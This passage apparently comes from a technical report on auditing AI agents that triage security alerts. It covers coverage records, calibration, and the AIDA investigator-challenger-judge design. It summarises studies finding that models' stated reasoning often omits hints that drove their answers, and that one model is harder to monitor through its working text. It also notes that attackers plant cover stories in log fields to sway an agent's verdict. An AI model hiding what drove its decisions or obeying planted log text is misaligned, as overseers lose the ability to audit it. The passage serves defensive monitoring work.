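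The sample is also narrow. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from scans of a web server, and two detection rules raised all 220 and no benign alerts. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms. Few real SOCs can have rules that separate attacks so cleanly, and the sample contains no stolen account like the one in the sign-in example. The 40.4% is a poor forecast for any particular SOC. The tendency to close alerts after an empty search seems more likely to appear in other SOCs, because it appeared in all five approaches, and a SOC can look for it in its own traces.

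### Missing identity data

Logs often make sense only alongside reference data, such as who owns a laptop, when someone normally works and whether they are on call. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) used a simulation to test what happens when this data is missing. The simulation has 200 employees, 343 devices and 35 log sources, and is modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure.

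One part of the simulated system adds up weak signs of trouble for each person and device, and raises an alert when the total is high enough. When Canale removed the device inventory, false positives rose 64%, from 31.0 to 50.7 a day, while recall barely changed. The software could no longer connect a laptop to its owner, so it treated them as two unrelated subjects, each with half the evidence, and raised alerts about both.

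In a separate experiment, a small language model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, decided which alerts analysts should see. When the model had the identity tables, 30% of all attacks reached an analyst. Removing the tables lowered this to 21% and left false positives unchanged. The 30% is low partly because the earlier stage had missed nearly half of the attacks before the model received any alerts. The run contained 73 attacks, so the drop was about seven attacks, too few for a precise estimate. But it makes sense that a model would misjudge a night-time sign-in without data on who works nights.

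Some sources matter far more than others. When Canale removed the logs of running programs and network connections on the production machines, one detection method's recall fell from 0.72 to 0.28. Removing performance traces and metrics, which made up 14% of the volume, made no measurable difference. Missing logs should therefore count against a verdict according to what they could have shown. The percentage of sources reached would not show this.

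Late logs did less damage. With realistic delays and 2% of events lost, recall fell from 0.623 to 0.579, and Canale attributes most of the drop to the lost events. But that method gathers evidence over hours, so it can wait for late records, unlike an agent that gives its verdict six minutes after a sign-in.

### Recording coverage

The first step is to label every search result as found, empty or failed. Tsegai and colleagues use ordinary software to run the model's searches, retry temporary failures, label the results and write them to the record before the model reads them. The model can still misread a label, but it can't change a recorded error to "no records". If the agent asks for a source that the SOC doesn't collect, the software should return a failure with that reason rather than a false empty result.

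Labels describe only the searches that the agent made. A coverage statement also lists the sources that it should have consulted, the ones it reached, and any that were late or silent. For the finance sign-in, with a few more invented details, it could look like this:

| Expected source | What it could show | State at 08:58 | Agent's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in log | The account's normal pattern | Current | Found, 41 records |
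| Device register | New phones and laptops | Current | Found, 1 record |
| Identity-check log | Who registered the phone | Unknown | Failed, credential expired |
| Mail audit log | New forwarding rules | Late, newest record 08:41 | Empty, 08:52 to 08:58 |
| Laptop telemetry | Whether the employee was at work | Current | None |
| Help-desk tickets | A request for a new phone | Not collected | None |

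The mail log's newest record is from 08:41, but search 3 covered 08:52 to 08:58. The search would have returned nothing even if an attacker had been creating forwarding rules during those minutes. A reviewer could not tell this from the verdict or the query alone.

Analysts should list the sources each type of alert requires, and software should record which of them the agent searched and which were missing. If the model wrote this record, it could leave out sources it had failed to search. Someone also needs to be responsible for updating the list, because a new mail system or a renamed log will make it wrong.

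The software should keep every result it retrieved, including those the verdict doesn't cite. Wang and colleagues compared the reports each agent wrote when it had all the logs with those it wrote when it had only laptop and server logs. In 27.3% of the cases where the second report didn't prove a step that the first had proved, the agent had retrieved the necessary records but hadn't cited them. A reviewer who sees only the citations might ask for more logs when the agent has already retrieved the evidence.

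An attacker can choose some of the text in logs, which can sway a model's verdict, so the record should mark the fields that outsiders can write.

### Checking the health of a source

To fill in the "state" column, the software has to check each source at the time of the decision. The simplest check compares the current time with the time of the source's newest record. The harder question is how long a gap has to be before it means trouble, which depends on how busy the source normally is. If records arrive independently at an average rate of *r* per minute, the chance of seeing none for *t* minutes is

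P(no records) = e^(−*rt*).

If the organisation's mail log normally receives two records a minute, the chance of a 17-minute gap is e^(−34), effectively zero, so such a gap means the log is late or has stopped. A log that receives one record every ten minutes would have a gap that long about 18% of the time, so the gap would mean little. In practice, records arrive in bursts and slow down at night, so a SOC should compare each source with its own history for that hour and not rely on this calculation alone. For a very quiet source, the SOC can send a harmless test event at regular intervals and check that it arrives.

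The check should find the newest record from the part of the source that the alert concerns, because one busy office can make a log look current while another sends nothing. It should also note the oldest record. If the SIEM keeps sign-ins for only 14 days, a search over 30 days will run without an error and return less than half the history the agent asked for.

The software must save these results with the investigation. If the missing mail records arrive at 09:20, an auditor who repeats search 3 in September might find a forwarding rule from 08:55 and conclude that the agent ignored it. The saved results would show that the record wasn't in the SIEM when the agent searched. The auditor can confirm this if the SIEM stores both when each event happened and when its record arrived.

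### When an empty search may support closing

A policy gate, a fixed rule outside the model, can use the coverage statement to stop the agent from closing alerts on weak evidence. At a minimum, the agent should never close an alert only because a search found nothing. Tsegai and colleagues propose that the agent close an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless explanation or has investigated thoroughly enough to justify closing it. Their system, AIDA, includes this requirement and missed 3.1% of the attacks in the main test, but it differs in so many other ways that the requirement's own effect is unknown.

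The ALERT-BENCH results give a rough estimate of the effects of such a rule. If the gate had blocked every closure where the agent had found no records, it would have prevented 211 of the 602 misses. It would also have held back 937 benign alerts, or between four and five for each attack it held back. The rule wouldn't have affected the other 391 misses, because they happened after the agent had found some records.

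In a real SOC, the gate would hold back more benign alerts for each attack it held, because attacks are rarer. At the rates seen in the test, it would hold back about 2 attacks and 181 benign alerts from a queue of 1,000 alerts with 10 attacks. Few teams could send all of those to analysts. The gate should first return the alert to the agent with a specific instruction, such as "repeat the search from the evening of 2 March", and escalate only if the evidence is still missing. Just telling the agent to keep looking would probably do little, given how ReAct behaved after repeated empty results.

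Some alerts will never have more evidence. A single scanning request may appear in only one log line, and the decision then has to be based on the content of the alert. The list of expected sources for that type of alert can be very short, so that the gate doesn't require records that can't exist.

Two of the searches for the finance sign-in returned records, so the minimum rule would let the agent close the alert even though the most informative search failed. The gate therefore also needs to stop the agent from closing an alert while any source that the SOC has marked as essential is delayed, sending no data or unreachable. For an unfamiliar sign-in from a new phone, the identity-check log is one such source.

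With that condition, the gate would block the proposal to close at 0.92. Someone would have to renew the expired credential so that the agent could repeat search 4. Once the mail log has caught up, the agent should also repeat search 3, starting from the previous evening. If the agent still can't read the identity-check log, the alert goes to an analyst with the verdict "undecided" and the missing check as the reason. She can then call the employee on a number the company already had and ask about the phone.

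## Whether the stated reasoning explains the verdict

A reviewer who has the evidence still wants to know how the agent got from that evidence to a verdict of "benign". Most agents supply text that seems to explain this. For the finance sign-in, it might read, "The employee has a new phone. The sign-in came from a familiar city, and there are no suspicious forwarding rules." This explanation may be true, but the agent could have written it even if it had based its verdict on something else.

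### Working text, explanation and trace

People use the word "reasoning" for three records. The first is the model's working text, also called its chain of thought or thinking tokens, which it writes before it answers. This text can be thousands of tokens long and often includes doubts and abandoned ideas. The second is the explanation, the short text that accompanies the verdict. The third is the sequence of searches and results in the trace, which software outside the model can record.

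The trace can show that the agent searched for newly registered devices and received one record, but not how much that record mattered to the verdict. The model generates both the working text and the explanation, so neither is a measurement of what happened inside it, although both seem to show how much the record mattered.

A SOC may not receive the model's working text at all. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and OLMo-Think, which anyone can download and run, generally produce it in full. The provider of a hosted model decides what to return, and some return only a summary. A SOC should therefore check the documentation for the exact model and settings it uses. The investigation record should also label the text as complete, summarised or missing, so that an auditor doesn't mistake a summary for the original.

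### Does the text state what drove the answer?

An explanation is faithful if it states the factors that led to the answer. It can be unfaithful even if every fact in it is correct. Suppose an analyst closed a similar alert about the same employee in February. The agent closes the March alert mainly because of that decision, but its explanation mentions only the phone. The reviewer would then check the phone and never ask whether the February decision was correct.

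Researchers usually test whether stated reasoning is faithful by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer, then checking whether the model's text mentions it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. He kept the 10,506 responses that gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint, then searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words related to the hint.

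| Where the hint appeared | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Working text only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Working text and final answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |
| Final answer only | 48 | 0.5% |

Someone who read only the final answers would have found the hint in about a third of these cases. The models differed greatly in how often they mentioned the hint only in their working text. Qwen3.5-27B did so in 19.6% of its cases and Step-3.5-Flash in 94.7%. Among the types of hint, the share was highest, at 72.2%, when the hint concerned an earlier answer, which should worry a SOC whose agents can look up past verdicts.

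Searching for words is a crude method because a model can paraphrase the hint, and words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for unrelated reasons. Some of the 10,506 responses may also be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint. Young therefore claims to have measured whether the text mentions the hint, not whether the text is faithful.

*Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier test by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. When hints had influenced the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of reasoning were longer than faithful ones, so length doesn't show that reasoning is faithful. The acknowledgement rates aren't comparable with Young's figures, because the tests used different methods. Young notes that the choice of classifier alone can shift a measured faithfulness rate by up to 30 percentage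 points.

Some researchers doubt that hint tests measure faithfulness at all. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint during a final check without having used it. If this is right, the published rates may overstate or understate how often reasoning is unfaithful. They still give a SOC no grounds for assuming that an explanation is complete.

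The working text is therefore more useful for finding leads than for proving anything. If it mentions the February closure, the reviewer has something to check, but if it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the closure played no part. An engineer can test whether the closure affected the verdict by repeatedly replaying the stored evidence with and without it. If the verdict changes, the closure matters, regardless of the stated explanation.

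The working text may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor through its working text than its predecessor was, and stresses the need for auditing techniques that examine more than that text.

### Short reasoning is not the same as auditable reasoning

Some systems offer a short list of reasons as the solution. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, describe AIDR, which gives each alert a risk level, a threat type and three to five brief reasons. To build the training data, a base model first writes ten to fifteen steps of reasoning for an alert whose correct label is known. Software then scores each step:

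score = relevance to the label / number of tokens.

A step's relevance is the size of the gradient, which measures how much the probability of the correct label changes when the step's text changes slightly. The software keeps the highest-scoring steps, and smaller models learn to write similar lists of steps.

AIDR assigned the right risk level to 94.2% of test alerts, compared with 90.1% for models trained to write longer reasoning. It also used 29% fewer tokens and took 2.31 seconds per alert, down from 3.89.

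Zhao and colleagues use "auditable" to mean that an analyst can read the reasons and that the system logs its decisions. They measured accuracy, speed, token use, recall and false positives. None of these measures shows whether the listed reasons determined the label, or whether an analyst could use those reasons to catch a mistake. They state that short lists of reasons improve analysts' confidence, but report no study with analysts.

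The relevance scores don't show whether the stated reasoning explains the verdict, because they describe the base model's response to training examples, not what the finished model relied on when it judged a new alert. The reasons don't have to cite particular records, and the scoring rule does not ensure that a failed search is listed. AIDR may be a good classifier, but the paper does not show that its decisions are easier to audit.

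### Checking claims against the evidence

A SOC may never know why the model reached its verdict, but it can avoid much of this uncertainty by checking whether the evidence supports what the agent wrote. The agent must cite a stored record for each factual claim, and a checker then tests whether the record exists and supports the claim.

Ordinary software can look up the record. It can also compare dates, counts, addresses and user names if the agent writes them in separate fields. A person or another model usually has to decide whether a record supports a sentence, and the model can make mistakes too.

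Each claim has to be small enough to check. "The employee has a new phone" combines two claims: that someone registered a phone, and that the employee did it. For the finance sign-in, the result could look like this:

| Claim | Cited evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The sign-in came from a familiar city | Search 1 | Supported, but by only 3 of 41 records |
| Someone registered a phone on 2 March | Search 2 | Supported |
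| The employee registered it | Search 2 | Unsupported, since the record doesn't establish who did |
| There are no suspicious forwarding rules | Search 3 | Overstated, since the search covered six minutes of a late log |

The proposal to close the alert depends on the third claim, which has no support. The analyst can see this without knowing how the model works internally. The fourth claim is that something is absent, which no single record can prove, so the agent has to cite the search and the state of the source.

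### Correct citations with a wrong verdict

An agent can cite real events and still misjudge the alert. In Canale's simulation, each answer had to list the events it relied on. No answer cited an event that was missing from the evidence, and for alerts that showed attacks, 56% to 68% of the cited events belonged to the attack. Even so, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 31 of 59 such alerts and Gemini 4 closed 21, and a checker that only looked up event IDs would have approved every one of these closures. Some of those attacks had also raised other alerts, but of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected, 17 disappeared from the analysts' queue with flash-lite and 12 with Gemini 4.

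A genuine record can also contain a lie. Canale's simulated attackers wrote cover stories into fields they controlled, such as a note that a debugger was "authorized by the SRE team for a production hotfix". (An SRE team keeps an organisation's online services running.) If the agent repeats that claim, it will cite a real record and match its wording. The checker should therefore flag any claim that rests only on text an outsider could have written.

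Models can also cite the right evidence but fail to draw the conclusion it supports. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates 51 days at a company where a malicious employee, Jax, phones a colleague, Chris. Seventeen minutes later, someone signs in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar Mac on a home network, using a one-time code. Chris normally signs in from an iPhone or Android device and approves a push notification. His ordinary sessions continue on the same day.

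All ten models in the test connected the call to the sign-in and recognised an attack, but only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that Chris was its victim. Opus argued that the device and sign-in method didn't match his habits, and that his normal activity had continued alongside the strange session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that his other sign-ins that day came from his known device on the company network, but still called him suspicious. DeepSeek v3.2 labelled his behaviour as that of a social-engineering victim, then returned a verdict against him.

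This was one attack on one invented employee, so it can't show how often models make the mistake. Flagging the account would also be sensible in a real SOC, because someone has to lock the attacker out. The harm would come from treating Chris as a suspect. But the same distinction matters for the finance sign-in, where the account holder and the person using the account may be different people. Checking each claim separately would not have caught the error, because the observations were correct.

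Flynt also had a problem with automatic checking. With looser instructions, Opus still identified Chris as the victim of a phone attack, but it described the attack in its own words. The scoring software accepted only labels from a fixed list, so it recorded that Opus had missed the attack. A SOC's checker could reject correct claims in the same way unless the agent has to choose its labels from the checker's list.

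### When a model reviews its own verdict

An obvious response is to have the model reconsider before it commits. Tsegai and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the ALERT-BENCH alerts, Self-Refine's self-criticism and Chain-of-Verification's checking questions, and both did more harm than good. The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

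| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed by the review | 95 | 157 |
| Wrong verdicts repaired | 16 | 25 |
| Correct verdicts broken | 79 | 132 |
| F1 before the review | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| F1 after the review | 0.550 | 0.371 |

Self-Refine mostly turned closures into escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification changed verdicts in both directions, but the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67 because it closed many that it had previously escalated.

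Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without retrieving any new record, only reinterpreting what it already had with its earlier argument still in its context. Models newer than GPT-4.1 may review their own work better, but a SOC shouldn't assume so. A line in the record such as "verdict verified by the agent" is not evidence that the verdict improved. The record should keep the verdicts from before and after the review, so that the SOC can use alerts whose true cause it knows to count how many verdicts the review corrected and how many it made wrong.

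### AIDA: an investigator, a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to separate the review from the original reasoning. Three model roles, here called the investigator, the challenger and the judge, share one record of the evidence. An alert goes through these steps:

1. The system writes the alert to a ledger, a log that accepts new entries but never overwrites old ones.
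2. The investigator requests up to five searches. Ordinary software runs them and adds the labelled results to the ledger.
3. The investigator commits to a thesis, which consists of a proposed verdict, citations to ledger entries and a confidence score. If it has used all five searches, it must commit with what it has.
4. The challenger receives the alert, the thesis and the evidence, but not the investigator's private reasoning. It checks that the facts in the thesis appear in the ledger. It then looks for evidence that contradicts the thesis, or names missing evidence that could change it. It can't run searches itself.
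5. The judge weighs the thesis and the challenge against the evidence. It either gives the final verdict or orders another round and names the evidence to look for. In the third round it must decide.

The fixed thesis gives the challenger a claim to attack that the investigator can't quietly adjust afterwards. Hiding the private reasoning is meant to stop the challenger from adopting the investigator's view of the case.

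The judge is instructed to escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of malicious activity, and to close one only with positive evidence of a harmless explanation or after a thorough investigation. Its instructions also describe a missed attack as much worse than a needless escalation. In the traces, AIDA averaged 4.79 tool calls before closing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one, which suggests that the instructions had an effect. However, the judge has no "undecided" verdict, so it still has to escalate or close the alert if the evidence in the third round meets neither standard.

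Tsegai and colleagues illustrate the process with an alert about a successful mail login by the user rebecca.blake. The login came from an address inside the organisation's network, and the SIEM rated its severity at 3 out of 15. The investigator found seven successful logins from that address within three minutes. It proposed escalating the alert, with a confidence of 0.95, on the grounds that a person wouldn't log in so often and a script probably had.

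The challenger objected that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network. A mail program that kept reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The judge agreed that nothing tied the account to an attack, found the login history complete enough, and closed the alert.

The judge was right that the alert was benign, but its argument is weaker than the result suggests. An attacker who already had the password and was working from a compromised machine inside the network would also produce successful logins, no failures and no outside addresses. The published trace, which is condensed, shows no check of which machine held the address or whether a mail program was running on it. The example shows a reviewer correcting an unsupported accusation, but it is less convincing as an example of requiring strict proof before closing an alert.

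The format makes this weakness easy to find. The thesis, the objection and the reason for the decision are separate entries that refer to the same evidence, so a later reader can disagree with one step.

### What AIDA's results support

On the 1,247 alerts of the main test, AIDA reached an F1 of 0.958, compared with 0.744 for Direct-Prompt, the best of the five simpler approaches. It missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Most of those escalations were real attacks, since attacks made up 18.0% of the sample and the published rates imply only 12 false alarms. Escalating 18.4% of alerts would be a heavy load in a real SOC, but at the same miss and false-alarm rates, AIDA would send analysts about 21 alerts from a queue of 1,000 containing 10 attacks.

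AIDA took an average of 12.7 seconds per alert and cost about $0.11, compared with $0.016 for Direct-Prompt. For 10,000 alerts a day, AIDA would cost roughly $1,090 a day and Direct-Prompt about $160.

Judging by the traces, AIDA's low miss rate seems to come from the investigator's initial thesis rather than the debate. The judge overturned that thesis in 31 cases, all of them benign alerts that the investigator had proposed escalating, so each reversal spared analysts a false alarm. Because no reversal led to an escalation and every investigation ended after one round, the investigator must have already proposed escalation for every attack that AIDA caught.

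Tsegai and colleagues removed each role in turn on 300 of the alerts, 54 of which were attacks, to find out what each contributed. The counts of misses and false alarms below are calculated from their published rates.

| Roles | Attacks missed | False alarms | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
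| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

Removing the judge left the final verdict to the challenger and lowered F1 by 0.057, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.008 to 0.131. Removing the challenger lowered F1 by only 0.006, and the interval of −0.020 to 0.061 includes zero, so the test doesn't show that the challenger helps. The challenger also more than doubled the number of tokens used.

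The comparison shows that a separate judge decides better than a challenger does. It doesn't establish that all three roles together do better than a lone investigator, because the interval for that difference, −0.004 to 0.093, includes zero. In the main test, a fixed threshold on the strength of the challenger's opposition would have produced the same verdicts as the judge, who reversed every thesis opposed with a strength of at least 0.8 and upheld all the others, where the strength never exceeded 0.2.

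On its own, the investigator did far better than the simpler approaches had done on the full sample. Much of AIDA's advantage may therefore come from its instructions, its labelled results and its record of the evidence. For instance, the instructions include a warning that the alert itself may be the only sign of a scan, which is useful when nearly all the attacks in the test are web scans. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated network.

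The result was similar on a second simulated network, with an F1 of 0.927 on 337 alerts. The system missed one attack there, the web scan it had searched for too narrowly, and the investigator, challenger and judge all agreed to close the alert. They had separate contexts but the same incomplete evidence, so their agreement added little support for the verdict.

The choice of model mattered more than any role. AIDA scored an F1 of 0.952 on the 300 alerts with the open-weight Qwen3.5 9B, 0.717 with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B, and 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B. A SOC that copies the design has to retest it with its own model.

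For the finance sign-in, a challenger that saw only the thesis and the evidence should easily be able to object that the thesis assumes the employee registered the phone, and that the search that could have confirmed this failed. This objection would be useful even without an automated judge, because the analyst could read it beside the proposal and decide for herself. It is unknown whether analysts would make better decisions that way. Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA only against labelled alerts and left its effect on analysts' effort and overrides to future work.

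## What a confidence score can and cannot decide

The agent attached a confidence of 0.92 to its proposal to close the finance alert. A SOC can easily turn such scores into a one-line rule, "close at 0.9 or above", and apply it to every kind of alert. The rule is safe only if the scores match how often the agent is right, and even then a threshold of 0.9 may be far too low.

### Where the number comes from

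The simplest way to get a confidence score is to instruct the model to write a number between 0 and 1. The model generates that number, such as "0.92", in the same way as the rest of its text, without measuring anything. Canale fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, on alerts with known answers, and every training answer included a confidence of 0.9. The resulting models output 0.9 with every answer, including the wrong ones.

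Software can instead read the score from the model's token probabilities. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability before it writes one. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, asked the model Qwen2.5-7B whether a web request was an attack, told it to answer yes or no, and calculated

P(attack) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

This avoids relying on the model's self-reported confidence, but the resulting score can still be far too high. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), which tests decisions inside agents, scores read from the Gemma model averaged 0.98, although only 79% of its answers were right. Reasoning before answering probably makes this worse, because by the time the agent writes "benign", the text it has already written supports that word.

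Another approach is to repeat the investigation and count the verdicts. If nine out of ten runs return "benign", the score is 0.9. This takes ten investigations and measures consistency rather than accuracy. When Canale repeated a triage run with the model's randomness turned down as far as possible, all 169 verdicts were identical, so any mistakes were repeated too. Kisielewicz and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation, asking the same question in four wordings and escalating when the answers disagreed. For the same number of false alarms, this caught fewer unfamiliar attacks than the score alone.

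Finally, a separate model can supply the score. Since September 2026, several companies have offered "decision models", also called System One models, which read an input once and return a probability for each allowed answer. Examples are Jev from TypeSafe, Clef from Cloudflare and the open-weight Laya. TypeSafe claims that Jev's probabilities are calibrated, and a SOC can check this itself.

### Measuring calibration

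A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the verdicts are right, so that about 90% of the verdicts given at 0.9 are correct. In an example with invented numbers, a SOC has established the true cause of 1,000 alerts and groups the agent's verdicts by stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 768 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
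| 0.80 | 150 | 114 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group:

ECE = Σ (verdicts in group / all verdicts) × |share right − mean confidence|.

Here it is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.019, so the stated confidence is off by about two percentage points on average.

The Brier score needs no groups. For each verdict it takes the stated confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, and averages the squared difference:

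Brier score = (1/N) Σ (*c* − *y*)².

A correct verdict at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The Brier score for the table is 0.071. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. In Canale's simulation, the confidences from the two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18, so by this measure the first did no better than a constant 0.5.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is too confident or too cautious. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports that a published version of Laya was too cautious. Its average confidence was 0.553, but 76.7% of its answers were right. The test cases were all synthetic, and a quarter of them were security incidents. Another language model supplied the reference answers, so "right" means agreement with that model.

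Nandakishore corrected most of the calibration error with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant *T* before turning them into probabilities. A *T* below 1 pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. With *T* = 0.469, fitted on half of the test cases, ECE on the other half fell from 0.204 to 0.037. But the correction barely improved how well the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. A wrong answer had a lower confidence than a right one about 77% of the time before the correction and 78% after.

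### What a good average hides

Suppose the 1,000 alerts in the table include 10 attacks, and the agent closed 7 of them at 0.95. Those 7 are among the 32 wrong verdicts in the top row. If the agent had instead caught those 7 and raised 7 false alarms, all at 0.95, neither the ECE nor the Brier score would change, because both score a missed attack the same as a false alarm at the same confidence.

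If the program that closed every alert in the earlier example stated a confidence of 0.99 each time, it would do even better on both measures, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.0099. For this reason, Kisielewicz and colleagues report calibration error together with a measure of how well a model ranks attacks above harmless requests. They also cite Liu's study of security decisions, in which average error was low even though models had labelled some attacks safe with high confidence.

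Opposite errors on different tasks can also cancel out in an average. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) inferred language models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they handed a decision to a person. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%. Under individual test conditions, however, its estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low on loan applications and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. None of the data concerned security. Similarly, *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) measured an ECE of 0.034 for Jev on one set of content-moderation prompts and 0.29 on filtering scientific documents. A SOC should therefore measure calibration separately for each type of alert and also count confident misses.

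A score also depends on how common attacks were in the data used to calibrate it. Suppose a model calibrated on equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests gives a request a 0.9 probability of being an attack, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one request in 1,000 is an attack, multiplying those odds by 1/999 lowers the probability to about 0.9%. The score of 0.9 is still useful for ranking requests, but it does not mean a 90% chance of an attack.

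*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) shows how assuming the wrong base rate can distort a probability that software calculates from several scores. The study used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, not security data. Language models scored each paragraph of a case, and formulas combined these scores into one probability that the court had found a violation. The formulas assumed that about 90% of cases contained a violation, as in the training data, but only half of the test cases did. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.158 to 0.457 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.205 to 0.463 with GPT-5.5. Simply averaging the paragraph scores gave an ECE of 0.160 and 0.125, respectively. An agent that merges a score from each search could make the same error, and an elaborate formula might make its result look more trustworthy.

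A confidence score may also fall too little when evidence is missing. When Nandakishore removed the customer's messages from customer-service cases, the model's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 33.2%, but its average confidence fell by only 0.113. The confidence score of 0.92 for the finance sign-in may likewise reflect little of the failed identity search, so the coverage statement has to be checked separately.

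### How low the chance of an attack must be

Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't settle whether to close an alert, because a wrong closure costs much more than an unnecessary review. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is an attack, *R* the cost of a review and *M* the cost of a missed attack. Escalating costs *R*, assuming that the analyst will recognise an attack. Closing costs nothing if the alert is benign and *M* if it isn't, so its expected cost is *pM*. Closing is cheaper only if

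*pM* < *R*, or *p* < *R* / *M*.

With invented costs of $20 for a review and $50,000 for a missed attack, closing an alert without review is cheaper only if the probability of an attack, *p*, is below 20 / 50,000 = 0.0004, or one attack in 2,500 closures. If the agent's 0.92 confidence in "benign" is calibrated and every other outcome counts as an attack, *p* is 0.08. Closing the alert then has an expected cost of $4,000, compared with $20 for a review. The agent's confidence would have to be above 0.9996 for closing to be cheaper.

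The 0.92 looks reassuring mainly because people compare it with 0.5 or with an exam mark. In the earlier queue of 1,000 alerts with 10 attacks, a random alert has a 1% chance of being an attack. If the 0.92 confidence that this alert is benign were calibrated, the alert would have an 8% chance of being an attack, eight times the average for the queue, which is a reason to look at it.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the same rule for any agent that can act or escalate. The agent should act only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − (review cost / error cost). They also prove that a constant bias in the confidence raises the expected cost. When the limit on the probability of error is as low as 0.0004, even a tiny bias matters. If the agent states a confidence of 0.9996 when the true probability is 0.9986, the risk of error is 3.5 times the limit, although an ECE of 0.001 would look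 excellent.

Telling the model how much worse a wrong answer is than an escalation isn't a dependable way to apply the rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and supplied an accuracy figure for each decision. Qwen3.5-9B then chose the option with the lower expected loss 63.9% of the time, compared with 62.0% when it wasn't given the ratio. Giving it the ratio and letting it reason at length raised this to 78.8%. The models also differed greatly in how readily they escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its decisions when the supplied accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Changing models could therefore change a SOC's closing rule even if its instructions stay the same. It is safer to put the calculation in a policy gate, where people can read it.

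### Why the costs are disputed

Neither cost has an obvious value. The survey for Prophet Security put the average investigation at 75 minutes. At an invented rate of $60 an hour, a review would cost $75, which raises the limit to 0.0015. A quick look at a sign-in might cost $5. The cost of a review also depends on how busy the analysts are. If they have no time left, reviewing one more alert means neglecting another, and the real cost is missing whatever the neglected alert would have revealed.

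The cost of a miss is even harder to estimate. Most stolen accounts may cause little damage, but a few lead to ruinous fraud, so the average depends on rare events that the organisation may never have experienced. A later alert may also catch an attack after the first alert is closed. If nine attacks in ten raise another alert in time, closing the first one costs about a tenth as much, and the limit rises from 0.0004 to 0.004. Interests also differ when an outside firm runs the SOC, because the firm pays for the reviews while its customer bears most of the cost of a break-in.

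A SOC may not be able to follow the rule strictly. In the earlier example, the selective agent closed 940 alerts and missed two attacks. At the invented costs, those misses cost $100,000, while reviewing all 940 alerts would have cost $18,800. Under the rule, analysts should therefore review every alert, but a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day cannot do this. It can instead rank alerts by risk and review as many as its analysts have time for, as long as it admits that staffing set the limit.

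The finance sign-in can be decided without a precise estimate of what a missed attack would cost. If a review costs $20, closing the alert at *p* = 0.08 makes sense only if a missed attack costs less than $250, and hardly anyone would put the cost that low for a finance employee's account. For closer decisions, the SOC should record the costs it assumed and who approved them.

If nobody chooses the costs openly, a model's training may set them implicitly. Canale also trained the small model by reinforcement learning, which awards points for good answers. Closing a benign alert scored 1 point and closing an attack scored −1. Sending an attack for review scored 0.5, and sending a benign alert for review scored 0. Closing therefore scored an average of 1 − 2*p* and reviewing 0.5*p*, so closing scored higher whenever *p* was below 0.4, which is 1,000 times the limit of 0.0004.

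Before the reinforcement learning, the model closed 36% of attack alerts on attack types withheld from training. Afterwards, it closed between 43% and 86% across six runs. Canale says the points probably explain the increase but could not test this directly. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger had mixed results.

### A confidence gate in practice

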